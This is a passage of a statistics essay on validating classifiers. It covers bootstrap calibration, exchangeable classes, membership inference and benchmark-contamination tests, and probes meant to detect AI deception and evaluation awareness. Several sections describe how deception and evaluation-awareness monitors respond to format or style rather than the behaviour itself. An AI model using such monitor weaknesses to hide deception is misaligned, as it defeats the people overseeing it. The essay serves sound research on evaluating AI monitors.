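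In the invented evaluation, the loss comes from the wider spread of the simulated counts. Suppose the analyst draws labels from the fitted null and, instead of the gain in log-likelihood, uses a simpler statistic, the number of deceptive transcripts that the probe flags. The simulated counts average 138.4 with a standard deviation of 5.7, so the real count of 166 is 4.9 standard deviations above average. Shuffling labels within each group of text-only decisions gave the same average but a standard deviation of only 3.1, which put the real count 9 standard deviations above average.

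The difference arises because independent coin tosses change how many flagged and unflagged transcripts are deceptive, which adds variation to the simulated counts. The gap between the real count and its prediction does not include this variation, because the analyst calculated the prediction from the real numbers of deceptive transcripts in each group. With this statistic, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.1% of the time. The conditional randomisation test in the previous section used flag rates estimated from the evaluation data, so it lost power for the same reason.

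Bayesian versions can be even more conservative. The posterior predictive p-value averages over a range of plausible parameter values instead of using a single estimate, but that range comes from the same data. In the example with four observations, Bayarri and Berger calculate that this p-value never falls below 0.12.

### Statistics that don't depend on the unknowns

An analyst can often avoid the problem by choosing a better statistic. *Improving the Reliability of Bootstrap Tests* defines a pivot for a model as a statistic that has, at each sample size, exactly the same distribution for every data-generating process in the model. If the statistic is a pivot, it doesn't matter which parameter values the analyst simulates from.

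The *t* statistic divides the average lead by a standard error based on how much the leads vary around their own average, rather than around zero. For the four testbeds, *t* is about 245, and the p-value is about 0.0000002 instead of 0.046. Because *t* is a pivot, the analyst would get this p-value by simulating from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 1,000, provided that each simulation recomputes the standard error.

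Robins and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough in large samples. The plug-in p-value is approximately correct if the statistic's average doesn't depend on the unknown parameters, even if its spread does. An analyst can give almost any statistic this property by subtracting the average that the fitted null predicts. The analyst must refit the null model to every simulated dataset, because subtracting the same number from the real statistic and all the simulated ones would leave their ranking unchanged. The gain in log-likelihood already has the required property, so the bootstrap test described above is well calibrated in large samples when its model is correct.

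Conditioning on a sufficient statistic removes the unknown parameters from the distribution of the data, because the statistic contains all the information in the data about them. For the decisions in the invented evaluation, the sufficient statistic is the number of deceptive transcripts in each group of text-only decisions. Shuffling labels within the groups keeps those numbers fixed, so it is a conditional test.

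For a continuous baseline score, the sufficient statistic of the logistic regression is the number of deceptive transcripts together with the sum of their baseline scores. With 400 different scores recorded to many decimal places, the real labelling may be the only one with exactly that sum, so shuffling can't produce any others to compare it with. Bayarri and Berger list the frequent lack of a suitable sufficient statistic as a main weakness of the conditional approach.

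The double bootstrap corrects the p-value instead of the statistic. The analyst simulates a dataset from the fitted null model, fits a new null model to that dataset, and simulates from the new model to calculate a plug-in p-value. After repeating this many times, the analyst ranks the plug-in p-value from the real data among the simulated ones. If plug-in p-values are rarely small under the null hypothesis, a moderately small one will rank as strong evidence. Robins and colleagues prove that the corrected p-value has the right distribution in large samples. They also give a shortcut, dividing the standardised difference by √(1 − *R*²). For the count of 166, dividing 4.9 by 0.54 gives about 9 standard deviations, which matches the result from shuffling.

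With 1,000 datasets at each level, a double bootstrap requires about a million refits. That is practical for a logistic regression on 400 cases, but much less so for a large model. Particle physicists face a similar computational burden when they correct for searching many measurements at once. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) describes a Large Hadron Collider analysis that uses about 100,000 simulations to get a p-value for each distribution it searches, then a second layer of simulations to find how often at least one distribution would have a p-value that small. This approach remains valid for searches that use machine learning, but it becomes computationally demanding when every simulation requires retraining a model. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu,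 Fisher and colleagues, 2026) runs into a similar limit when testing whether a statistical model is adequate. It uses a parametric bootstrap when simulation and fitting are fast, and falls back on a visual comparison for earthquake-wave models that are too slow to refit.

### Estimates treated as known

Fitting the null model to separate data prevents the test statistic from influencing the fit. In the debate over Bayarri and Berger's proposals, the statistician Michael Evans argued that this was the only way to avoid using the data twice, according to *Rejoinder* (2000). But the fitted model still has estimation error, and a test that ignores this error rejects the null too often.

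Suppose an analyst measures the text-only classifier's accuracy on 400 transcripts, then tests the probe on another 400 as though the baseline's figure were exact. If the two are equally accurate and all decisions are independent, the difference in measured accuracy has twice the variance assumed in the test. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level will then reject the null hypothesis about 12% of the time. Measuring the baseline on 4,000 transcripts instead would lower this to 5.8%.

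Robins and colleagues found the same problem with a subtler method, which estimates the parameters from the information left in the evaluation data once the test statistic is known. The estimate is then uncorrelated with the statistic, so the test is no longer conservative. But if an analyst plugs in the estimate and ignores its error, the false rejection rate is 7.7% at *R* = 0.5 and 24% at *R* = 0.9.

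Bayarri and Berger recommend p-values that also start from the remaining information but average over the parameter values consistent with it. The simulations then include the error in the estimate. Robins and colleagues confirm that these p-values are correct in large samples under standard conditions. In simpler cases, an analyst can achieve much the same by drawing a new parameter value for each simulation from a distribution that reflects its standard error, or by simulating the baseline's measurements as well, as in the third row of the table above.

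### A null model with the wrong shape

All these corrections assume that the null model can describe the data for some choice of parameters. If the data follow a curve that the null model leaves out, the bootstrap test can give misleading results, just as the Wald test can.

Suppose the text-only classifier measures how detailed a transcript is. Its score Z is −1 for 100 terse transcripts, 0 for 200 ordinary ones and 1 for 100 elaborate ones. Of the terse and elaborate transcripts, 80% are deceptive, compared with 20% of the ordinary ones. The probe flags exactly the transcripts that score −1 or 1. Its decision is therefore determined by Z, so it adds no information beyond Z.

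In a logistic regression on Z, the predicted probability can only rise or fall steadily with Z. Since deception is equally common at both ends, the best slope is zero, and the null model gives every transcript a 50% chance of being deceptive. Its log-likelihood is −277.3. Adding the probe's decision raises this to −200.2, a gain of 77.1. Labels drawn from the null model have no U-shaped relationship with Z, so they give gains above 1.92 only 5% of the time. The test strongly rejects the null model because that model cannot fit the U-shape in the real labels.

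Even with a much weaker curve, such as deception rates of 56% at the extremes and 44% in the middle, the test would wrongly reject about two-thirds of the time with 400 transcripts and almost always with 4,000. Simulating more labels would not help, because every simulation has the same error.

With Z² added to both regressions, the null model fits the U-shape exactly and the probe's gain falls to zero. The analyst could also have found the problem before the test by comparing predicted and actual rates of deception at different values of the baseline's score. Without Z², the model predicts 50% everywhere, but the actual rates are 80%, 20% and 80%. An analyst who selects the form of the curve after looking at the labels should repeat the selection on every simulated dataset, because it is part of the fitting.

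### A contamination test that failed several ways

Braun ran into most of these problems in a single-author preprint of August 2026, while developing the test for memorised benchmark questions described earlier. The test trains a probe at each layer to separate questions that a model may have memorised from reference questions that it probably hasn't seen. The early version used the accuracy of a surface-feature baseline to estimate how well surface differences alone could separate the two sets. This estimate was poor, and the test's false rejection rate rose from 3% to 99% as the set of control features grew.

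The next version instead compared layers with one another to test whether the probe's accuracy rose through the network. Its null model assumed that surface differences are equally easy to detect at every layer, and the test failed in two simulators where this was false. In the first, surface differences became 50% stronger with depth, and the test rejected a true null hypothesis 72% of the time. In the second, they faded with depth, and the test never rejected a true null hypothesis but had no power to detect memorisation.

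Braun then estimated the shape instead of assuming it. The method divides some of the reference questions into two groups that differ in a surface feature, trains probes to separate the groups, and subtracts the resulting pattern across layers from the pattern in the real comparison. The model has presumably seen neither group, so this placebo pattern should reflect only surface differences. With the correction, false rejection rates ranged from 3.3% to 8.3% across the two simulators. In one simulator, making the placebo groups half as large as the sets in the real comparison raised the rate from 6.7% to 21.7%, because a probe's accuracy depends on how much data it has. Group size made no difference in the other simulator.

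Another alternative kept the trained probe fixed and resampled only the questions. When nothing had been memorised, it rejected the null hypothesis up to 8.7% of the time, compared with 2.0–2.5% for shuffling the labels and refitting the probe. Resampling questions measures how much the probe's accuracy varies between questions, but leaves out how much the probe itself would change with different training questions. The evidence for this failure is modest, because Braun describes using 40 to 60 simulated datasets per setting, and with so few, a rate of 8.7% isn't clearly above 5%.

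The corrected test still treated the placebo pattern as known, and this affected the results on real models. Braun used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated by adding randomly selected questions from PIQA, a benchmark on everyday physical reasoning, to the training data. Because the selection was random, the added and withheld questions should differ only by chance. The four comparisons used either 7 or 50 copies of each added question, and probes that read either the full record or only the question.

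| Copies of each question | Text the probe read | p-value with the placebo treated as known | p-value with the placebo's error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Full record | 0.210 | 0.312 |
| 50 | Question only | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 7 | Full record | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 7 | Question only | 0.909 | 0.803 |

The p-value of 0.0075 would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which raises it to 0.03. But the placebo depends on a random division of the reference questions. When Braun repeated the division with eight random seeds, the standard deviation of the placebo correction across seeds was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution it was compared with. Adding random noise of that size to every simulated statistic raised the p-value to 0.0745.

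This is about the expected change. A one-sided p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to 2.43 standard deviations. The placebo's error in that comparison was 1.31 times the null's standard deviation, so the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²), or 1.65, times the null's. The result therefore falls from 2.43 to 1.48 standard deviations, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.07.

Other details made the original result doubtful. Seven copies had apparently left a clearer trace than 50, and the estimated effect changed sign when the probe read only the question. Braun therefore reports no detection.

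The simulations had not revealed the placebo's error because they split the reference questions by a variable closely related to the one that generated the surface differences. With real text, the analyst has to guess which surface feature matters. When Braun weakened the relationship between the two simulated variables, the standard deviation of the correction rose about twentyfold.

The p-value of 0.0745 is approximate. The calculation assumes that the placebo's error is normal and independent of the rest of the test, although both use some of the same reference questions. It also uses a standard deviation estimated roughly from only eight divisions. Even if the other assumptions hold, the plausible range for that standard deviation corresponds to p-values from about 0.03 to 0.20, so the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the model retained no trace of the questions.

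## When positive and negative cases come from different sources

Braun needed a placebo because the suspected questions and the reference questions came from different collections, and a probe can learn to tell the collections apart. The same problem arises whenever researchers take positive and negative cases from different sources.

Suppose the 200 deceptive transcripts in the invented evaluation all came from a benchmark for AI agents, and the 200 honest ones from customer-service logs. A probe that recognised benchmark transcripts could label 332 of the 400 correctly without detecting deception. A permutation test would correctly reject independence with a tiny p-value. This would be strong evidence that the two collections differ, but it wouldn't show that deception is the reason.

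### Exchangeable classes

Researchers can attribute a difference between two classes to a property only if the classes would otherwise be exchangeable. This means that if the property had no effect on what the classifier reads, swapping cases between the classes would not change the joint distribution of the data. Any difference beyond chance must then come from the property. The table ranks four common designs by how well they usually meet this requirement.

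| Design | How the classes arise | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A random draw decides which cases get the property | Only chance differences |
| Matched pairs | Each case has a partner that lacks the property | Whatever else changed when someone made the partner |
| Split of one corpus | Both classes come from the same collection | Filtering that affects one side more than the other |
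| Split by date | Cases before a date form one class and later cases the other | Anything that changes over time |

If a developer tosses a coin to decide whether to train on each document, the two groups of documents differ only by chance. Matched pairs keep most of the content constant, but creating the second member of a pair may change more than the property being classified. For example, if a language model writes one member of every pair, a classifier can learn to recognize that model's phrasing.

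A random split of one corpus amounts to random assignment, as long as both parts get the same treatment afterwards. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how removing duplicates can give the two parts different distributions. Suppose the corpus contains two copies of a rare document. If developers remove duplicates within the training set but check test documents only against the training set, they delete one copy when both land in the training set and keep both when both land in the test set. On some splits of a benchmark that screened its test documents in this way, other researchers found that a classifier using only word counts had an AUROC of up to 0.86.

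The ranking is only a guide, since a careless pairing can be worse than a careful split. But even a careful split by date has the problem that every case in one class is older than every case in the other.

### Classifiers that never query the model

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Most attacks use the model's loss on the text, which tends to be lower for texts it was trained on. To evaluate an attack, researchers need members (texts in the training data) and non-members. Developers of large models rarely publish a random held-out sample, so researchers often use older texts as members and texts published after the training cutoff as non-members.

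If texts were assigned to the training set at random, a text's content would be unrelated to its membership. A classifier that reads only the texts, without querying the model, would then have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, so a much higher score is direct evidence that the classes weren't exchangeable. Lying, however, can change the wording of a transcript, so a text-only classifier that detects deceptive transcripts may be responding to deception itself.

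In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built such "blind" classifiers for eight published datasets. One type looked for dates in the text, another used word counts, and a third looked for rare words or strings that were much more common among members. On every dataset, a blind classifier scored higher than the best published attack.

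| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book extracts) | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
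| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

WikiMIA's members date from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 onwards. A rule that labelled a text a member if its latest date fell before 2023 caught 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, more than the best attack. For arXiv papers, Das and colleagues classified a paper as a member if it cited only work from before 2022, which caught 10.6% of members with no false positives.

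Some clues to membership remained even after deliberate attempts to match the classes. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books published between 1850 and 1910, but the site added the non-members later than the members. By then the standard preface had changed, and a link that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". The non-members in LAION-MI are foreign captions translated into English, limited to a subset that a classifier could not easily distinguish from members on average. Some of the members still contained Cyrillic letters or unusual spaces that the translation model rarely or never produced.

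Clues like these can have little effect on an average measure such as AUROC. A classifier that catches 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1% and guesses on all other captions has an AUROC of only 0.54.

The evidence that the datasets are flawed is stronger than the evidence that blind classifiers beat the attacks. Three of the blind classifiers' leads in the table are less than one percentage point. On BookMIA, when Das and colleagues split the data so that no author had books in both the training and test sets, the blind classifier's AUROC fell to 0.803, below the attack's 0.880. On Gutenberg, restricting the blind classifier to the text of the books reduced its TPR from 55.1% to 16.6%, slightly below the attack's 18.8%. Most of the blind classifiers also learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks don't do. But even the reduced scores are far above chance, which is enough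 to show that the classes differ in ways unrelated to the model.

Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations reveal nothing about how much a model leaks. They write that the attacks may be ineffective, but don't show that the attacks extract no information from the model. An attack could use both real traces of training and clues about dates. It would therefore be better to test whether the attack's score adds information to a blind classifier's score than to compare their accuracies.

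### When nobody can sample from the null

Authors and publishers would like to use membership inference to prove that a company trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue from four premises that no such attack can prove this for a commercial model, however much the attack improves.

1. Convincing evidence must have a low false positive rate. It must be unlikely to arise if the developer did not train on the text.
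2. This rate is a probability over models. It is the chance that a model trained on the same data without the text would produce the same evidence.
3. Outsiders can't train such models, because they don't know the data or the procedure and couldn't afford to repeat the training.
4. No substitute reliably gives the same rate.

The second premise matters because an accuser normally has one model and many texts. Suppose that models trained without a certain article still have a low loss on it half the time, because of randomness in training, but always have a high loss on other unseen articles. The false positive rate for that article is 50%, but an accuser who tests a thousand other unseen articles will report a rate of zero.

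Most of the paper is about the fourth premise. Articles published after the training data ended differ from earlier ones in the ways that blind classifiers exploit. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces those differences but leaves very few articles to test. The test may also miss real use of a source if the developer copied it long before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may be wrong too, in which case some supposed non-members are members.

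Another proposal is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but drafts often differ in quality, and publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web but not on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require a copy of the web in which those pages were about Leo Osborne.

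The argument doesn't apply when the text's owner has randomised something before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, hidden where only web crawlers are likely to read it. Such a planted string is called a canary. If the model's training data doesn't depend on which number the newspaper drew, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The newspaper can therefore rank the real number among, say, 999 randomly drawn alternatives, without retraining a model or knowing the training data. If the real number has the lowest loss, the p-value is 0.001.

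Zhang and colleagues allow two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark, in which a random secret key makes some words slightly more common in the published text, and the owner can test the model for traces of this pattern. The other is getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. They estimate the second method's false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A long, unpredictable passage has an enormous number of plausible continuations.

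That estimate assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely, which Zhang and colleagues call a simplification. Nobody samples from the null here either. Verbatim extraction is convincing because even a very large error in the assumption would leave the false positive rate close to zero, whereas a low loss has many ordinary explanations. By the paper's argument, then, ordinary membership inference cannot have a guaranteed false positive rate, but a low loss could still be weak evidence.

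Zhang and colleagues also accept membership inference when researchers control the training, for example to test a privacy defence. Researchers can then train models with and without a text and measure the false positive rate directly.

### Testing the order of a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives a null model that requires neither retraining nor a set of non-members. The test uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary and the model never saw the file, the model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If the model memorised the file, it should assign the published order a higher probability.

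The basic test works like a label permutation test, but it shuffles the order of the questions instead of the labels. The analyst computes the log-probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, does the same for many random shuffles, and converts the published order's rank into a p-value with the usual Monte Carlo formula. Every version contains the same questions, so differences in topic, date or style can't affect the result. If the benchmark's creators shuffled the file before publishing it, the published order works like a canary string.

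Getting very small p-values would take too many shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It cuts the file into blocks (50 in the main experiments). In each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A *t* test then checks whether these differences are positive on average. This version is only approximately valid, and its proof requires the questions to be independent draws from one distribution.

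To measure the block test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten small benchmarks. For the three benchmarks that appeared once in the training data, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. For the seven that appeared at least ten times, all were below 10⁻¹⁰. In further experiments, the test reliably detected benchmarks only when they appeared about four or more times.

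Oren and colleagues then tested four public models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value for a single benchmark was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions called ARC-Easy. Multiplying it by 28, the number of pairings of the four models with the seven single-file benchmarks, gives 0.028. They describe the result as borderline and do not claim to have proved that any of the models was contaminated.

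Their main worry is that a benchmark's order may not be arbitrary. A file might number its questions or place near-duplicates side by side, and a model could then assign the published order a higher probability without having seen the file. As a check, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers. None of its seven p-values was below 0.2. This is reassuring, but only a documented shuffle by the benchmark's creators would guarantee that the order was arbitrary.

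The test also detects only one kind of contamination. It would miss contamination if the developer had shuffled the questions before training, or if the model had learned from the documents on which the questions were based. A large p-value therefore doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated. Oren and colleagues argue from their experiments that the public models probably hadn't seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times, though the test's sensitivity may differ for models trained on much more text.

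### Attacks on cleaner splits

Most membership inference attacks score close to chance when the classes come from the same corpus. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five attacks on models trained on the Pile, a public collection with an official test set. AUROCs were below 0.6 for every type of text except computer code, where they reached about 0.72. They attribute the higher scores in earlier work to differences in date between the two classes.

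They also found that the boundary between members and non-members is blurred, because much of a non-member's text can still appear in the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a non-member from Wikipedia also occurred somewhere in the training data, and for computer code the figure was 76.9%.

CheckMIABench, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, avoids the problem with duplicates by splitting the data by when the model trained on it. Developers of open models usually remove duplicates, shuffle the data and train on it in the shuffled order, saving copies of the model along the way. A copy saved partway through the first pass has been trained on the earlier documents but not the later ones, and which documents came earlier depends only on the shuffle. For the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues used a copy saved at step 97,000 and took members from before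 that step and non-members from the next 1,500 steps.

Blind classifiers did no better than chance on this split, with AUROCs from 0.490 to 0.505. The six published attacks did no better, with AUROCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five Pythia models and standard errors of about 0.013. On a larger model, OLMo 7B, the highest of five AUROCs was 0.521, which isn't significantly above chance either.

The models may still leak some information despite these results. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a two-sided test at 0.05 has 80% power only if the true AUROC is about 0.536 or more. Wang and colleagues also left out attacks that compare the model with a separate reference model, the most successful approach overall in Duan and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may still work on computer code, and that other researchers have succeeded against pre-trained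 models by training many reference models. Wang's team considered this too expensive to repeat. Their method needs a public record of the training order, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

### Probes that follow format

Probes for evaluation awareness are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers often train them using benchmark questions as examples of evaluation and real user prompts as examples of deployment. But benchmark questions also differ from user prompts in format, for example by having lettered answer options.

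In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was an evaluation. The study used four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary user prompts of similar length, suitable user prompts that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which stood in for evaluation prompts in a casual format. Devbunova trained one probe on only the first two groups, as in earlier work. A second probe was trained on all four, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

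| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector. Rewriting user prompts in a formal academic tone while keeping their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality.

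Devbunova interprets the second probe's success as evidence that it learned the evaluation context. However, every deployment prompt still came from one collection of user conversations, and every evaluation prompt came from a benchmark. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a perfect score on those lines may mean that the probe recognised the collection. Devbunova acknowledges that the dialogue lines are only an approximation, does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness, and tests only linear probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

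### Probes that follow style

Matched pairs can have a similar problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (May 2026) gave four Gemma 3 models, with between 1 and 27 billion parameters, factual questions under two system prompts, one asking for honest answers and the other for false ones. Both classes contained the same questions, so the topic couldn't reveal the label. Probes on the four models reached AUROCs of at least 0.998.

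Kumar then added an instruction about style to both prompts, such as answering like a pirate or a robot. The original probes' average AUROC over eight styles fell to between 0.485 and 0.759, and was lowest for the largest model. Probes trained on ordinary answers plus four of the styles did much better on the other four, with average AUROCs of 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow.

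For the largest model, varied training data accounts for only part of this improvement, because Kumar also chose a different layer in the second experiment. At that layer, a probe trained only on ordinary answers already had an average AUROC of 0.921 on the four unseen styles, compared with 0.485 in the first experiment. Varied training data raised the average from 0.921 to 0.983, and most of the remaining improvement probably comes from the change of layer.

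It is also unclear whether the probes detect deception. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the answer still contained the correct information. In the two models Kumar checked, the probes scored these cases as highly as successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar writes that the probes detect the "deceptive prompt regime" and may be responding to an intention to deceive or simply to the instruction. Kumar doesn't claim that the results extend to spontaneous deception or other model families.

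The two classes are a good test of whether the probe detects an instruction to lie but a poor test of whether it detects lying, because every deceptive case has the instruction and no honest case does.

### What a baseline can repair

A strong baseline can expose a difference in origin and measure how much of a classifier's performance it could explain, but only if the baseline's input contains that difference. Kumar's text-only baseline had AUROCs of only about 0.48 to 0.56. Word counts would have separated the two system prompts almost perfectly, so the baseline's input presumably left the prompts out, and the low AUROCs may not mean that the full text was uninformative.

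If some sources contain both classes, an analyst can also compare cases within each of those sources. Suppose the agent benchmark supplied 180 deceptive and 20 honest transcripts, and the customer-service logs supplied 20 deceptive and 180 honest ones. A classifier that recognises only the source would be right 90% of the time, but its AUROC within each source would be 0.5. If the transcripts are otherwise independent, a one-sided test that shuffles labels within sources has about 80% power to detect an average within-source AUROC of 0.62.

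If all the deceptive transcripts come from the benchmark and all the honest ones from the logs, shuffling within sources changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. Testing whether the probe adds information to the baseline doesn't help either. The probe can't add anything to a baseline that identifies the source perfectly, and a noisier baseline has the same problem as the noisy measure of tone described earlier. The developers have to collect honest transcripts from the benchmark and deceptive ones from the logs. In this example, replacing 40 of the 400 transcripts is enough to make a test possible.

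New data are also needed when the label is in doubt. Kumar suggests that only a dataset of deception without instructions to deceive could settle what the probes detect. For membership inference, developers have to prepare the data before training begins. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering the whole corpus and removing duplicates, then setting aside a random part as non-members.

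## What a small or large p-value establishes

In the low-disagreement version of the invented evaluation, the probe wins 16 of its 20 disagreements with the text-only classifier, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.012. That small p-value is not enough to conclude that the probe is a better safety detector than what a developer already has. The conclusion also assumes that the null model was right, the baseline was the best available, the labels are correct, the lead is large enough to matter, and the test cases resemble those in use. The p-value can't establish any of these assumptions, and people often misread the p-value itself.

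### What a p-value is not

*The ASA Statement on p values* (American Statistical Association, 2016) calls the p-value useful but commonly misused and misinterpreted. Under its principles, a p-value can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model, but it doesn't measure the probability that a hypothesis is true or the size of an effect. The statement also advises against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The Association for Psychological Science lists all six principles in *Statistics Organization Speaks Out on P Values*.

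A p-value isn't the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose developers test 100 probes on 400 transcripts each, where ten probes are truly three points more accurate than the baseline and the other 90 are equally accurate. At the low rate of disagreement, a two-sided test at 0.05 gives a significant win to about 77% of the better probes and 2.5% of the others. That makes about 7.7 true wins and 2.3 false ones, so 23% of the significant wins come from probes with no advantage. At the high rate of disagreement, the test detects only 29% of the better probes, and the share of false wins rises to 43%. With the same cut-off, this share depends on the test's power and the proportion of probes that are truly better, neither of which can be read from a p-value.

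The p-value also depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compared two standard learning algorithms on a hepatitis dataset. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 cross-validation results and 0.048 with all 100. The extra results made the difference significant at the 0.05 level, although it was almost certainly smaller than one percentage point.

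### The chance of replication

If the observed effect is the true one, an experiment with a p-value of 0.01 has about a 73% chance of being significant again at the 0.05 level when repeated exactly on new data from the same population. Many researchers believe the chance is 99%. *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments* (Berrar, 2024) derives formulas for this chance, which is the power of the repeat. If the test statistic is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and its observed value is z, the chance of another significant result in the same direction is about Φ(z − 1.96). A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to z = 2.58, which gives the 73%. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96, which gives about 50%.

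If one classifier wins x of N comparisons and needs at least s wins for significance, the estimated replication probability is the binomial probability of s or more wins in N when each has probability x/N. The probe won 16 of 20 disagreements and needed 15, so the estimate is 80% if the repeat also has 20 disagreements. However, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's underlying win rate runs from 56% to 94%, and those two rates give replication probabilities of 7% and over 99%. In a similar example, Berrar concedes that the interval is too wide to be useful in practice.

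Berrar recommends aiming for a p-value of about 0.003, which gave a replication probability of around 95% in ten-fold cross-validation and in simulated comparisons over 20 or 44 datasets. The replication probability for a given p-value depends on the design. Under the normal formula above, a p-value of 0.003 gives only 84%, and 95% requires a p-value of about 0.0003.

Estimates of the chance of replication are also too high for results noticed because they were striking. One of Berrar's simulations compared two algorithms on 20 datasets, and 54% of repeats were significant. But in 90 of the 1,000 runs, the better algorithm happened to win on 18 datasets, with a p-value of 0.0004. A researcher who saw only one of those runs would estimate a 99% chance of replication.

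### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed a stricter standard than a small p-value. On her account, a rejection supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. The test against chance is a severe test of the claim that a probe does more than guess, because a guesser would almost certainly fail. But a probe that responds only to wording would almost certainly pass, so the test isn't a severe test of the claim that the probe detects deception.

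Severity also applies to claims about the size of a lead. If the observed lead is d, the severity of the claim that the true lead exceeds δ is the probability of observing a lead smaller than d if the true lead were only δ. This probability is approximately Φ((d − δ)/SE), where SE is the standard error of the observed lead. The table shows the results for the probe's observed lead of three points.

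| Claim about the probe's true lead | Severity with low disagreement | Severity with high disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0 points | 0.997 | 0.92 |
| More than 1 point | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| More than 2 points | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| More than 3 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| More than 4 points | 0.18 | 0.32 |

When the classifier and the baseline disagree on few items, the data are good evidence that the classifier leads by more than one point but poor evidence that it leads by more than three, even though three points is the best estimate.

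These figures cover only the possibility that the developer's conclusion is false because the true lead is smaller than claimed. Analysts can't calculate severity against an explanation that nobody has thought of. The five premises are useful because each suggests another way the conclusion could be false.

### The null model

Benavoli and colleagues object that the null hypothesis that two classifiers are exactly equally accurate is practically always false. With a large enough sample, a test will therefore reject it for almost any pair, and the analyst will learn only what was already known.

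The objection applies to a null hypothesis of exact equality but not to a directional one. The hypothesis that the probe is no more accurate than the baseline could easily be true, and in the low-disagreement version the one-sided p-value against it is 0.006. Using a margin, as described earlier, answers the objection more fully.

The independence assumption is a more serious worry. The p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.5 when the wins and losses fell in only three scenario families. An analyst can't prove that any null model is right, but can check whether the conclusion holds under the least favourable plausible model, here by using a test that treats whole families as units. If the p-value stays small, the premise doesn't depend on the independence assumption.

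### The baseline

No one can conclusively show that a classifier beats the best possible baseline, because someone may always think of a better text feature or prompt.

The developer's claim is only about "what we have", though, and an operator can list that. The list should include easy changes to the existing monitor, such as a new threshold or retraining on the probe's labels, since the operator could make these changes instead of installing the probe.

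A claim about why the new classifier won needs a stronger baseline. The axial probe in *Telling FIBS*, described earlier, beat the older Did-You-Lie probe by 0.19 in median AUROC. But its training data was 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, while the older probe's was a model's answers about which country a city is in. Up to about 0.11 of the gap comes from differences other than architecture, which the developers haven't separated. This matters to a researcher who wants to show that the axial design is better, but not to an operator choosing between the two finished probes.

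### The labels

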